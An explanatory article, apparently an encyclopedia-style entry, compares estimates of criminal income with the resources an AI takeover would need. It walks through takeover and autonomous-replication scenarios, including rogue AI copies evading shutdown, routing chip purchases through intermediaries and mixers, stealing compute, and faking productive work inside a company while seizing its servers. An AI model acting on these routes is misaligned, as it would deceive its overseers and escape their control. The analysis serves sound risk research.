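# Global illicit financial flows and the resources an AI takeover would require

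## What is being compared

Illicit financial flows are money that someone earns, moves or uses illegally. International agencies, police forces and campaigning groups have tried for decades to estimate them, and their figures range from tens of billions of dollars a year to several trillion, depending on what they count. An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes. The two subjects are related mainly through the question of how AI systems would fund a takeover.

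An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would still need chips, which cost money to rent, buy and power. It would have no lawful owner to pay for them, and a computer program cannot ordinarily open a bank account, sign a lease or take out a loan in its own name. It might do legitimate work under a false identity, use stolen computing time, or persuade someone to pay. But crime is the obvious source of income for an operator outside the law, and much crime can now be committed with only a network connection.

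Crime totals are appealing as a reference because one more criminal, however able, seems unlikely to take more in a year than all the world's criminals take together. But an AI system able to run thousands of frauds at once might enlarge the market instead of taking a share of it, so the present total is not a fixed limit. The total is also divided among a great many people, who spend most of it on things other than computers. It is still useful as an upper reference if one knows what it refers to, but that is hard to establish.

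### One fraud and its several sums

In an invented example, a caller abroad persuades a retired teacher to send $100 to a fake investment fund. She reports the loss to the police the same day, and her bank stops $10 before it leaves. The other $90 reaches an account in the caller's country. The fraud group pays $15 to another criminal for a list of telephone numbers that included hers, and $25 to its callers, who spend it. It gives the remaining $50 to a launderer, who keeps $10 as his fee and moves $40 to a shell company's account in a third country, where it is falsely recorded as consultancy income. The organiser of the fraud spends $10 of that on rent and restaurants and has $30 left.

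| Quantity | What it measures | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Victim loss | What victims report, or what an estimator thinks they lost | $100 reported, $90 in the end |
| Criminal revenue, or criminal proceeds | Everything the crime brings in during a period, before any cost | $90 |
| Value added | Revenue less goods and services bought from other businesses; wages stay in | $65 for the crew |
| Amount laundered | Money whose criminal origin someone disguises in order to spend or invest it openly | $50 |
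| Amount crossing a border | The sum of all transfers from one country to another | $90 + $50 = $140 |
| Investable profit | What remains after costs, partners' shares, laundering fees, seizures and consumption | $30 |

All the figures in the right-hand column are correct, and the largest is more than four times the smallest, but only the last row shows money that could be used to buy computer chips.

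Adding up the revenues of criminal businesses can count the same money twice. The crew took $90 from the teacher and paid $15 to the seller of the list and $10 to the launderer. Their three revenues total $115, although only $90 left her bank. Value added avoids this double counting by subtracting what each business buys from others. The crew bought $25 of services, so its value added is $65. If the other two bought nothing, theirs is $15 and $10, and the total is $90 again. Laundering can also inflate the figures. If the launderer passes the $50 through four accounts, the suspicious transfers will add up to $200.

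Money that crosses borders more than once can also be counted twice. Two United Nations bodies, the Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and the Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), share responsibility for the official indicator of illicit financial flows, which covers only money entering or leaving a country. UNODC and UNCTAD's *Conceptual Framework for the Statistical Measurement of Illicit Financial Flows* (2020) separates income generation, the cross-border transaction that brings in the illicit income, from income management, the later transfer that turns this income into assets or consumption. The teacher's $90 is income generation and the launderer's $50 is income management. Under the framework, statisticians should record the two separately to avoid counting the same money twice. If the caller had lived in the teacher's town, the $90 would not have crossed a border, and the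 measured flow would have been $50 instead of $140, even though each criminal earned the same amount.

The cocaine trade shows the same shrinkage from sum to sum in a real market. UNODC's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking and other transnational organized crimes* (2011) traces the world's cocaine money for 2009. Users paid about $85 billion. Production cost about $1 billion, most of which went to farmers in the Andes, leaving about $84 billion (99% of user spending) in what UNODC calls gross profit. About $53 billion (62% of user spending) was available for laundering, and about $26 billion (31%) left the jurisdiction where traffickers made it.

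The $84 billion in "gross profits" still includes the money that smugglers and street dealers live on. The fall to $53 billion comes largely from the retail level, where UNODC estimated that 46 percent of gross profits were available for laundering, compared with 92 percent at the wholesale level. This is probably because dealers with modest incomes spend them in cash on food and rent and have nothing left to launder. The $26 billion deserves more caution than the other figures because it comes from a "gravity model" rather than observed transfers. The model predicts where money will go based on how attractive each place is to launderers, and UNODC itself warned that the result rests on a large number of untested assumptions.

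Cocaine also shows why harm is a poor guide to criminal income. Drug buyers get what they pay for, so there is no victim loss like the teacher's, but there are hospital bills, lost working years and violence. UNODC put the social and economic costs of drug abuse at about twice what traffickers earn, and at three times in the United States and the United Kingdom. A headline figure for the "cost of crime" can therefore be far larger than what criminals received.

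### What counts as illicit

The phrase "illicit financial flows" has no settled definition. *Measures that Miss the Mark* (Hunter, 2018) found disputes over each of its three words. Global Financial Integrity, the Washington organisation that coined the term, defines it as illegal movements of money or capital from one country to another. The African Development Bank's definition, "money illegally earned, transferred or used", does not mention a border. "Financial" may or may not include smuggled gold. The World Bank does not count legal tax planning as "illicit", while UNODC and UNCTAD include aggressive tax avoidance, even when it is legal, because it can harm a country's development. *Illicit Financial Flows* (Collin, 2020) describes a framework that ranges from cross-border money laundering to tax evasion.

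The breadth of the United Nations indicator of illicit financial flows makes it nearly unusable for estimating what a criminal could collect, though this matters less for most other purposes. Much of the money it counts has an owner who intends to keep it. For example, the indicator includes profits that a multinational company shifts to a low-tax country, but an AI system could get those profits only by robbing the company, a separate crime that would yield a different amount. The indicator also excludes thefts whose proceeds never leave the country, even though the thief could use that money. No simple correction turns a total of illicit financial flows into a total of criminal revenue, because it includes money that criminals don't collect and omits some that they do.

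Hunter also points out that the best-known measurements cover much less than the definitions do. Prominent estimates work from gaps in trade and balance-of-payments statistics (a country's record of its dealings with the rest of the world). These gaps are best suited to detecting trade misinvoicing, which means falsely stating the price, quantity or kind of goods on customs documents to move money across a border. The estimates largely miss the proceeds of drugs, extortion or fraud. Readers may well take a figure labelled "illicit financial flows" for the income of criminals, when it mostly reflects misinvoicing by importers and exporters.

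Treating estimates of the shadow economy as a measure of crime would be a similar mistake. The term covers all economic activity hidden from the authorities. Some of it is criminal, but most is lawful work that somebody has not declared, such as plastering done for cash or selling from an unregistered market stall.

Figures for particular crimes are usually easier to interpret, though they too mix the quantities in the table. Statistics on business email compromise, a fraud in which a hijacked or imitated business email account diverts a payment, generally measure victim loss, because victims file the reports. Ransomware is extortion by locking or stealing a victim's data and demanding payment. The ransom is revenue for the extortionist, but the victim also loses weeks of business, from which nobody gains. For crimes paid in cryptocurrency, on-chain estimates add up the payments to addresses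 that an analyst has attributed to crime. These estimates can be close to criminal revenue if the analyst counts only payments from victims and customers, but if they include transfers between criminals, they have the same fault as the $115 in the teacher's case.

### Years, fortunes and shares

The usual way to convey the size of a crime figure is to divide it by world GDP, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking of countries drawn from the October 2026 forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the total for 2026 just above $128 trillion, so one percent is about $1.28 trillion. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gave $126.3 trillion. This six-month revision is about as large as the $1.6 trillion that UNODC estimated was available for laundering from all the world's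 crime in 2009, so there is no point in quoting shares of GDP to a second decimal place.

Both figures use market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices of things like haircuts and housing in poorer countries, the IMF's figure for world output in the same year is $222.8 trillion, and any given crime figure would be little more than half as large a share of it. Market rates are the right choice here because chips sell on a world market, and sellers in Taiwan or California don't charge less to buyers from countries where living costs are lower.

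Dividing illicit flows by GDP compares two different kinds of quantity. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a data series of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reproduces the World Bank's definition of GDP as the sum of the value added by all producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. GDP counts each dollar of output once, but totals of money laundered or sent abroad can count the same dollar more than once, as the teacher's $100 showed. The often-quoted claim that criminals launder 2 to 5 percent of world GDP therefore compares money moved with value added. This gives a fair indication of size, but it does not mean that laundering makes up 2 to 5 percent of the economy.

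A percentage also needs a stated year and scope. UNODC estimated all criminal proceeds in 2009 at $2.1 trillion, or 3.6 percent of the world economy, which was then less than half its present size in current dollars. It put the proceeds of transnational organised crime that year at $870 billion, a figure that excludes burglary, most fraud and other crimes that stay largely within one country. Of that $870 billion, $580 billion was available for laundering. Figures for "crime" taken from this one publication can therefore differ by a factor of more than three.

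All of these figures are yearly flows, not accumulated wealth. The organiser who clears $30 a year from the teacher and her successors will have $300 after ten years if she invests nothing and the police never find her. Whether she can afford something that costs $200 depends on how long she can wait, and an AI system that people were trying to shut down might not have ten years. People can also make the opposite mistake by comparing a famous criminal's lifetime takings with one year of a company's spending.

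Illicit market totals combine the income of many separate operators. On UNODC's figures, a single operator with a tenth of the entire cocaine trade in 2009, from Andean farms to street sales, would have had roughly $5 billion available for laundering that year, before laundering fees. That is a large sum, but only about a quarter of one percent of UNODC's total for all crime. A market's total is the most a newcomer could take by displacing everyone else in it. The newcomer's actual income would depend on how fast it could grow, how strongly rivals and police resisted, and how much money its victims had left.

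### Three yardsticks for the price

The other side of the comparison is the cost of an AI takeover, for which there is no agreed figure, and it is not obvious that a takeover has a price. The cost would depend on how capable the system was initially, whether it already ran in a data centre whose electricity somebody else paid for, how many people helped it, and how soon everyone else noticed. A takeover might be cheap if it relied on persuasion or a few well-chosen computer intrusions, but it might equally be impossible to buy with any sum of money.

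Frontier compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run the most capable AI models, does have a price. It provides three points of comparison, whose prices differ by several orders of magnitude.

The smallest requirement is the cost of keeping AI copies running. A trained model is a file, and each working copy of it needs chips for as long as it works, so the cost recurs and grows with the number of copies and the hours they run. An operator that could pay it would have secured its survival and a workforce, but the workforce would be no more capable than the original model.

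Training a frontier model costs far more, and developers need most of the money before they have a usable model. This cost would matter if a rogue system needed a better successor, either to outwit its pursuers or to keep up with newer, legally operated models. The total depends on what one counts, since developers pay for earlier experiments, data and staff as well as the final training run.

Matching the leading developers is the most demanding of the three. The relevant measure is capital expenditure, a company's spending in a year on long-lived assets such as data centres. Because the leaders still have the data centres they built in earlier years, a newcomer that equalled their spending this year would still have fewer machines. It would also have to spend openly. Unlike someone renting a few servers under a false name, a buyer ordering chips by the hundred thousand and arranging the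 power for them has to satisfy manufacturers, utilities and planning officers about its identity.

Each AI cost should be compared with a different measure of criminal money. Running copies of an AI is a recurring cost, so it should be compared with a single operator's yearly investable profit. A training run should be compared with what that operator could save before someone stopped it. Only the leading developers' spending is large enough to compare with the revenue of whole criminal markets, and to match it the operator would need to capture most of a market and convert the proceeds into money that a chip manufacturer would accept.

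## Three views on whether crime could pay for an AI takeover

Criminologists and people who write about AI takeover seldom discuss each other's subjects, so most of the relevant arguments address the question indirectly. Some authors ask how a rogue AI, meaning one that runs outside anyone's control, could support itself. Others study what happens when someone gives a cryptocurrency wallet to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software with little supervision. Their arguments support three views, which are that crime could pay for a takeover, that criminal income would fall short, and that money is the wrong thing to measure. Some critics hold both of the last two views because they expect the danger to come from AI systems that never need to buy anything.

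### Crime could pay

None of these authors makes the whole case that crime could pay. Assembled from what they do claim, it has five premises.

1. The pool is large: criminals take enough money each year that a small part of it would matter to a buyer of frontier compute.
2. One operator can take a sizeable share of the pool.
3. Enough of that share survives as investable profit.
4. More labour brings in more money, so an AI system can raise its income by running more copies of itself.
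5. The remainder buys enough computing, or enough of whatever else a takeover requires.

The amount an operator could invest is the pool of criminal proceeds multiplied by the share it collects and the fraction it keeps, so errors in these three numbers also multiply. UNODC put all criminal proceeds in 2009 at $2.1 trillion. An operator that collected one percent of that and kept a quarter would have about $5 billion a year to invest. If each of the three numbers is three times too high, the true amount is 27 times smaller, or roughly $200 million. The premise about labour is meant to explain how a newcomer could collect as much as one percent.

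The fullest statement of this view is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used to train the system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could "make more money and buy or rent more hardware" to run further copies, and he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

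Karnofsky proposes research and quantitative trading as sources of income, not crime, and mentions blackmail only as a way of recruiting people. Still, an AI that could not pass a broker's identity check could do much of what a fraud gang does by telephone and email, and copies skilled enough to trade would presumably be skilled enough to deceive. The scale of his scenario is harder to carry over, because his AI population begins with a developer's entire training cluster, whereas an escaped AI on one rented server would have to earn the money to grow from almost nothing.

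Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a forum post discussed at length on LessWrong, starts from that lower end. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" means an AI copies itself to new machines, pays for them, and changes its methods when something stops working. Segerie supposes that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, costs $1 an hour. An AI that earned a steady $1 an hour could keep itself running, and one that earned more could pay for copies, which would then earn money themselves. He expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks that by then nobody could get rid of them. He puts the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 percent if such AIs could adapt fully, hiding from pursuers and resisting shutdown.

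Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give similar reasoning the form of two conditions. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its lineage persists when new copies come online faster than anyone can take the old ones down. The two conditions can be joined in a simple growth rate:

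*growth per hour = (r − c) / b − d*

Here *r* is what one copy earns in an hour, *c* is what it costs to run, *b* is the cost of starting another copy, and *d* is the fraction of copies that police or hosting companies remove each hour.

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That averages $1.19 an hour over the whole week, slightly more than Segerie's $1. Suppose a copy earns $1.20 an hour, costs $1 an hour to run, and needs $20 to start another. It can pay for a new copy every 100 hours. If the authorities remove a copy after 200 hours on average, the population doubles in about six days. But if competition among the copies lowers earnings to $1.05 an hour, each needs 400 hours to pay for a new one, and the population dies out even though every copy still makes a profit. Crime could raise *r* well above what blog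 posts bring in. It would also raise *d*, because people who have lost money are more likely than blog readers to complain to their banks and the police.

Work on cryptocurrency offers the best support for the premise that enough money survives. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2026) contrast cryptocurrency with banks, which ask who their customers are and can freeze an account or halt a payment. A blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, has no bank in the middle. Holding money on it requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate for itself. Marino and Juels argue that even when people identify an agent's harmful transactions, "there may be no practical way to stop them".

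Their running example is an agent that launches a pyramid scheme after its owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The scheme runs as a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out automatically and that even its author cannot later alter, so it may keep collecting from victims after someone shuts the agent down. Smart contracts would also help with hiring. A supplier who would never trust an anonymous customer may trust a contract that releases payment on delivery, and need not know that the customer is an AI.

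Marino and Juels accept that these protections have gaps. Many exchanges check identities, so the authorities can still act when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The issuers of major stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze particular holdings. Investigators may also be able to use the public ledger to trace a payment years later. Marino and Juels answer that a careful agent could use exchanges with lax checks, or mixers, which pool many users' coins to obscure where each came from. This is plausible for modest sums, but a larger operator would have to pass much more money through the same few services, which would make it easier to notice.

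Some AI agents already have wallets. Someone gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency, and the agent promoted the coin until its holding was worth over $1 million. But the agent had not earned its initial coins, and the market price of a thinly traded coin overstates what a large holder could get by selling. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), the agents in *Spore.fun*, an experiment that began in 2024, hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep, and breed successor agents. They run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that hide an agent's keys even from the person who deployed it. Some lineages survived in the market and others died out, which suggests that agents can sometimes pay for their own upkeep by selling tokens, but this is far less than a sizeable share of the world's criminal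 revenue.

Holders of this view can set a low threshold for the last premise. Karnofsky writes that "a relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown could be sufficient" to house a huge population of AIs, which would then recruit allies, earn money and develop weapons. If he is right, a rogue AI need not match the spending of the leading developers and may not need to train a successor soon. Its costs would then be close to the lowest of the three yardsticks, the cost of keeping copies running.

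### Criminal income falls short

People who study illicit finance have raised doubts about the size of the pool of illicit money, and these doubts don't depend on any view about AI. Hunter argued that the best-known totals mostly reflect false invoices. If so, a fixed percentage of those totals means less than it seems to.

Critics within the AI debate have focused on labour and spending. In the discussion of Segerie's post, one argued that rogue AIs would have to live at the fringes of society and devote much of their effort to evading people who wanted to shut them down. Running more copies would make them easier to detect. Once they were spending serious amounts of money, they would also have to deceive the police and anyone else who might wonder where it came from. In the growth formula, *d* rises with the number of copies, so growth slows and stops at a size that depends on how hard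 people look. The critic thought superintelligent systems could manage all this, but systems around or slightly above the human level probably could not.

Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by considering prices. The commenter argued that before any AI can escape and support itself, companies will be running profitable agents lawfully, and they will keep adding agents as long as each earns more than its computing costs. This will lower the price of AI services or raise the price of computing until the profit disappears, so a rogue agent offering the same services would have no profit to live on. This argument about lawful work applies only partly to crime. Gangs using AI would compete with a rogue agent for victims and reduce its profits, but law-abiding companies stay out of fraud, so profits may last longest there.

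Qu and colleagues consider self-funding AI agents a near-term possibility, but found "limited evidence that they can function as economically autonomous entities over extended periods". They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the work to a professional standard. AI systems have advanced considerably since then. The lack of good measurements may matter more than that score. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark records both an agent's earnings and its spending, and an agent that finishes a job can still lose money on it.

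Money alone would also not keep an AI running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, disputes companies' claims that wallets make agents autonomous. A wallet lets an agent make payments without a person's approval, which the survey calls automation, but the people who administer the agent's servers can still switch them off. The AI's money may then be safe from confiscation but of no use to anyone. Supporters of the view that crime could pay for a takeover would point to the decentralised networks described in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which sell the use of AI models by smart contract and have no single administrator who could be asked to cut off an AI. Their objection holds only if those networks have enough suitable chips for sale.

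The remaining premise concerns what the money could buy. The critic who thought that copies would give themselves away conceded that it would be hard to stop rogue AIs from committing crimes, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. On this view, an AI could steal money successfully and still be unable to spend it on compute.

Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on testing AI agents at the evaluation organisation METR, disagreed in a comment about how easy that would be. He argued that large numbers of untracked GPUs around the world could be bought or rented with minimal identity checks. A rogue AI could pay people to buy chips in shops, have orders delivered through intermediaries, or recruit someone to set up a fake AI company. It could house the chips in ordinary office buildings or with data-centre operators who ask few questions, and divide itself into dozens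 or hundreds of separate cells so that losing one did not expose the rest. Wijk compared eliminating it to attempts to wipe out insurgencies and hacker networks, which have a poor record. Another participant reported renting three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the week before without an identity check.

Wijk accepts that money would buy rogue AIs their survival, but not a place among the leading developers. "I think the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply", he wrote in the same comment, and he expected their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over where new chips went. He declined to claim that they could obtain even 5 percent of the world's GPUs, or an amount competitive with a well-resourced lawful company, or that the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover.

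His rough calculation gives some idea of what survival involves. He considered whether 20 servers with eight H100s each could together run a 10-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre connection. He thought it borderline but probably possible, at around 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and warned that he had reconstructed the numbers in haste. At Segerie's illustrative dollar an hour, those 160 chips would cost about $1.4 million a year, which a moderately successful gang could afford. However, a forum commenter more recently pointed out that the largest openly available models keep growing and are already hard and expensive to host without a big company's economies of scale. As those models grow, a competitive rogue AI would cost more to run.

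The critics also argued that, to stay relevant, a rogue AI would have to improve itself as fast as the leading developers improve their models, with far less computing power. Other participants suggested that a good hacker could steal the developers' progress instead of repeating it, and that a rogue AI could catch up if governments slowed the developers down. One critic replied that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to crack down on rogue AIs. A participant who took rogue AIs more seriously thought it might be considerably harder to cut them off completely than to slow the companies down, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work.

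### Money is the wrong measure

Some people who doubt that a rogue AI could buy its way to power are just as worried about a takeover. The critic who was unconvinced by the threat of self-funding AIs was more concerned about the millions of AI systems that companies will deploy deliberately, some on sensitive work such as building better AI. Those systems would already have chips, electricity and permission to use them. Another participant in the discussion added that AI developers may by default give their own systems great freedom inside the company, with few controls.

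Karnofsky describes how AIs working for a company might carry out such a takeover. They find weaknesses in the security of its servers and create what he calls "fakery", so that they appear to staff to be making money for the company while they use the server farm as their own headquarters. The company continues to pay the electricity bill. If this happened, an AI's bank balance would be a poor measure of its power, and a takeover at a large developer could begin with billions of dollars' worth of equipment and no criminal revenue.

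Theft of computing time has a similar effect on the calculation. One participant in the discussion of Segerie's post thought that rogue AIs might end up with more computing power than the AI companies, because the companies obey the law and the AIs could take whatever they could break into. The participant also wondered whether a good enough hacker might get more than 90 percent of the internet. Most of those machines are ordinary computers with slow connections between them, so they would be a poor substitute for a data centre, and their owners would try to regain control of them. But an hour on a good chip is as useful to a rogue AI stolen as rented, and no estimate of illicit financial flows would include the stolen hour.

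People can also supply things without payment. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might win human allies through deception or threats, or through honest promises of good treatment later, on the grounds that "We're probably going to end up in charge somehow". Allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs' headquarters would belong to humans on paper. A government might even agree to shelter the AIs. Recruits who believed the promise might work for nothing. Others would want wages, and in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs would give some allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The AIs would therefore still need some money, though less than a data centre would cost.

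A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected to the idea that AIs inside companies could conspire. The reader argued that firms have good reasons to keep the AIs they run loyal, and will use other AIs to watch them. Any method that let AIs with different owners learn to trust one another would probably help the overseers too. If the AIs plotted by email, an investigator could read the mailboxes, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that nobody should assume such oversight will succeed, and that in the essay he asked only what AIs could do if they did set themselves against humanity.

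Chip scarcity is another reason to doubt that money is the right measure, but this one makes a takeover look harder, not easier. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind Nvidia's Nemotron models, on how difficult it is to get chips for his researchers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, tells him that they "are sold". If a senior researcher at the company that makes the chips has trouble getting them, an anonymous buyer with laundered money would seem to have little chance.

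The anecdote is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Nvidia's researchers compete for chips with outside customers who pay the company, so naturally the customers win. An owner who won't sell scarce chips at the list price may still sell or rent them at a higher one. A shortage raises the price and lengthens the wait, which matters a great deal to an operator in a hurry, but chips can still be bought or rented.

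The argument is stronger for goods that do not exist yet. Another reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that an AI that meant to do without humans would need robots, perhaps a million of them, to run power stations, drive lorries, and build more robots. No robots of the time could do this work, the reader noted, so the AI could not have bought them at any price. Someone replied that the AI could rely on existing chips and scrap for decades while it built up an industry. A takeover also does not require killing everyone, and an AI that kept people working under its direction would not need the robots.

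### What would change their minds

People who think crime could pay for an AI takeover should become less confident if the largest criminal operators on record turn out to have kept too little, after costs, to buy much frontier compute. Criminals who already use AI would provide better evidence, because a human organisation is an imperfect guide to an AI one. It would weaken the premise about labour if gangs that multiply their AI callers earn less and less from each additional caller, and banks and police notice them sooner. Profits that rise in step with the number of callers would support the premise.

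Those who expect criminal income to fall short should change their minds if there is a well-documented case of an AI agent paying all its running costs from crime for several months, despite efforts to stop it, and using the surplus to expand. Such a case would count for more than any estimate. Qu and colleagues want tests that measure revenue and cost together under realistic conditions, and these could show whether such a case was getting closer. Critics whose argument rests on the supply of chips should also change their minds if a front company bought thousands of advanced GPUs with criminal money and kept them running for a year.

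Someone who thinks money is the wrong measure might reconsider if AI developers could show that their systems couldn't divert computing power without being caught, even in tests where capable systems tried hard to do it. An AI would then have to get its resources from outside the developer, where most of them have a price. Someone who holds this view mainly because chips are scarce would instead need to see a buyer with no connections get frontier chips in bulk during a shortage, simply by paying more.

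## The estimate that 2 to 5 percent of world GDP is laundered

The claim that criminals launder 2 to 5 percent of world GDP every year comes from a 1998 speech. The lower end probably goes back to a rough calculation about drug sales in the 1980s. Later researchers reused parts of that calculation, so estimates that seem to support one another sometimes rest on the same guess.

### From drug sales to a consensus range

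The Group of Seven industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to help protect banks from money laundering. An FATF working group then tried to estimate how much money was laundered, starting with drug money. According to UNODC, the working group estimated that drug users in the United States and Europe spent about $124 billion a year, $108 billion of it in the United States. It estimated that about $85 billion of this, between two-thirds and 70 percent, was available for laundering. It also assumed, in effect, that drugs produced a quarter of all laundered money. This implied a total of $340 billion, about 2 percent of world GDP in 1988.

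The result is very sensitive to the assumption that drugs produced a quarter of the total. Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, attributed 47 percent of American criminal income in 1990, excluding tax evasion, to drugs. In Australia in 2003, the share was 15 to 18 percent. If the American share held for laundered money worldwide, $85 billion of drug money would imply a total of about $180 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. The Australian share would imply roughly $500 billion, or 3 percent.

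The drug figure was doubtful too. In *Money‐Laundering*, the Dutch criminologist Petrus van Duyne (1994) objected to the FATF's assumption that police intercept 10 percent of the drug trade. If police seize 10 tonnes of cocaine in a year and that is a tenth of what traffickers shipped, 90 tonnes reached users. If it is a fifth, only 40 tonnes did, and the estimate of sales falls by more than half. He also objected to the FATF's use of street prices, which include the takings of small dealers who launder little.

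On 18 October 1994 the Financial Times reported, citing British and American officials, that criminals laundered roughly $500 billion a year through the world's financial system, again about 2 percent of GDP. Peter Quirk, an adviser at the IMF, noted in the Fund's magazine, Finance & Development (1997), that this figure had no stated basis, and suggested that it might be an informal update of the FATF's work. If so, it did not confirm the FATF's 2 percent. Quirk also explained that people had come to rely on "consensus" numbers because attempts to measure underground economies had given results too far apart to use, from 4 to 33 percent of GDP for the United States alone.

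The range itself appeared four years later in *Address by Michel Camdessus* (Camdessus, 1998), a speech he gave to the FATF in Paris on 10 February as managing director of the IMF. He said that "2 to 5 percent of global GDP would probably be a consensus range". In the same sentence, he said that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and that the FATF certainly had a better evaluation. However, his lower figure had probably come from the FATF's own rough calculation.

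The origin of the upper figure is more obscure. UNODC reports that the World Bank traced the range to a 1996 IMF working paper by Vito Tanzi, but that nobody has documented how the IMF arrived at it. Walker and Unger (2009), in *Measuring Global Money Laundering*, write that even academics doing intensive studies within the IMF could not retrace the method. They call it "more a wet finger approach than serious measuring".

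Between 1996 and 2000, the FATF tried to replace its early estimate by bringing together the main institutions and experts in the field. Reuter, who worked on the final study, acknowledged that the attempt had failed, mainly for lack of data. The FATF then recommended that countries estimate their own criminal proceeds and laundering, but few did.

### Pooling the estimates

By 2011, UNODC had enough published figures to combine. It expressed each as a share of GDP in its own year, averaged the shares, and applied the averages to world GDP in 2009. This produced estimates of $2.1 trillion in criminal proceeds (3.6 percent of GDP) and $1.6 trillion available for laundering (2.7 percent). The laundering estimate is within the range Camdessus gave.

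UNODC gives two ranges around the 3.6 percent estimate. Its executive summary gives 2.7 to 4.4 percent, or $1.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion in 2009 dollars. Its key findings give 2.3 to 5.5 percent, or $1.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The narrower range is a 95 percent confidence interval around the mean of a list of global estimates. For the wider range, UNODC combined the limits from that list with those from a group of national estimates that it had scaled up to the world.

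A confidence interval of this kind measures how closely the published estimates cluster. It indicates how close their average is to the truth only if the estimates are independent and do not all err in the same direction. Seven of the 19 estimates on the list come from the work of one economist, Friedrich Schneider of the University of Linz. Six are his figures for successive years, from a statistical model of hidden activity, and the seventh is UNODC's extension of them to 2009. Counting Schneider once, and using the midpoint wherever an author gave a range, widens the interval to roughly 2.6 to 5 percent.

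A formula shows how much shared sources matter. If *n* estimates are equally uncertain, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

If the errors in 19 estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them is only as precise as averaging 1.9 independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation, but estimates that share a model, a drug figure or a laundering ratio will tend to err in the same direction. Averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share.

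The national estimates also have problems. They cover six industrial countries. Criminal income, excluding tax evasion, was between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of GDP in five of them and 7.7 percent in Italy. Most of the Italian figure came from SOS Impresa, an association of businesspeople formed to resist mafia protection rackets. It had estimated organised crime's drug income at €60 billion, more than five times the highest alternative that UNODC found. UNODC replaced that component and kept the others. The average, weighted by the size of each economy, is 2.5 percent with Italy and 2.0 percent without it.

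UNODC then multiplied the 2.5 percent by 1.4, because crime appears to be larger relative to the economy in poorer countries, and reached 3.5 percent for the world. It took the multiplier from Raymond Baker, the founder of Global Financial Integrity, who estimated dirty money crossing borders at 3.6 percent of GDP worldwide and 2.5 percent for industrial countries, a ratio of about 1.4. Leaving out Italy would have lowered the world figure to 2.8 percent.

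Baker's total, 3.6 percent of GDP, is also one of the four figures averaged to estimate laundering. The other three are the FATF's old calculation with newer drug data (2.4 percent), the scaled-up national estimates (2.5 percent) and the list of global estimates (2.5 percent), which all use the FATF's assumption from the 1980s that about 70 percent of the money is laundered. About two-thirds of Baker's total is commercial money, which businesses move by misstating prices or faking transactions, mostly to evade tax. He attributed about 1.2 percent of GDP to crime, and using that figure instead would lower the average from 2.7 percent to a little over 2 percent.

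The same few experts also worked on the UNODC study. John Walker, whose estimates are on the list, was a consultant, and Schneider and the Dutch-based economist Brigitte Unger sat on the group that reviewed its methods. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but it left few outsiders to question assumptions that everyone had used before.

Some of the evidence is more independent. UNODC built its estimate of the world drug market, $322 billion in 2003, from data on production, consumption, seizures, prices and purity. That market alone was 0.9 percent of world GDP, so it is hard to believe that all criminal proceeds total far less than 1 percent. The estimates for the five countries other than Italy also draw on separate national records. They support the view that crime brings in a few percent of GDP, but they cannot show whether the figure is 2 percent or 5 percent.

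The figure for transnational organised crime, 1.5 percent of GDP, involves another conversion. Global Financial Integrity had estimated that 12 illegal trades were worth about $650 billion a year in total, with drugs and counterfeit goods accounting for almost nine-tenths. This was 1.1 percent of GDP in 2009. But some of the largest components dated from earlier years, when the world economy was smaller, so UNODC divided the total by the average GDP of 2000 to 2009 instead, which gave 1.5 percent. It then applied that percentage to the larger GDP of 2009 to get the often-quoted $870 billion. This assumes that the trades had grown in step with the economy.

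### Walker's gravity model

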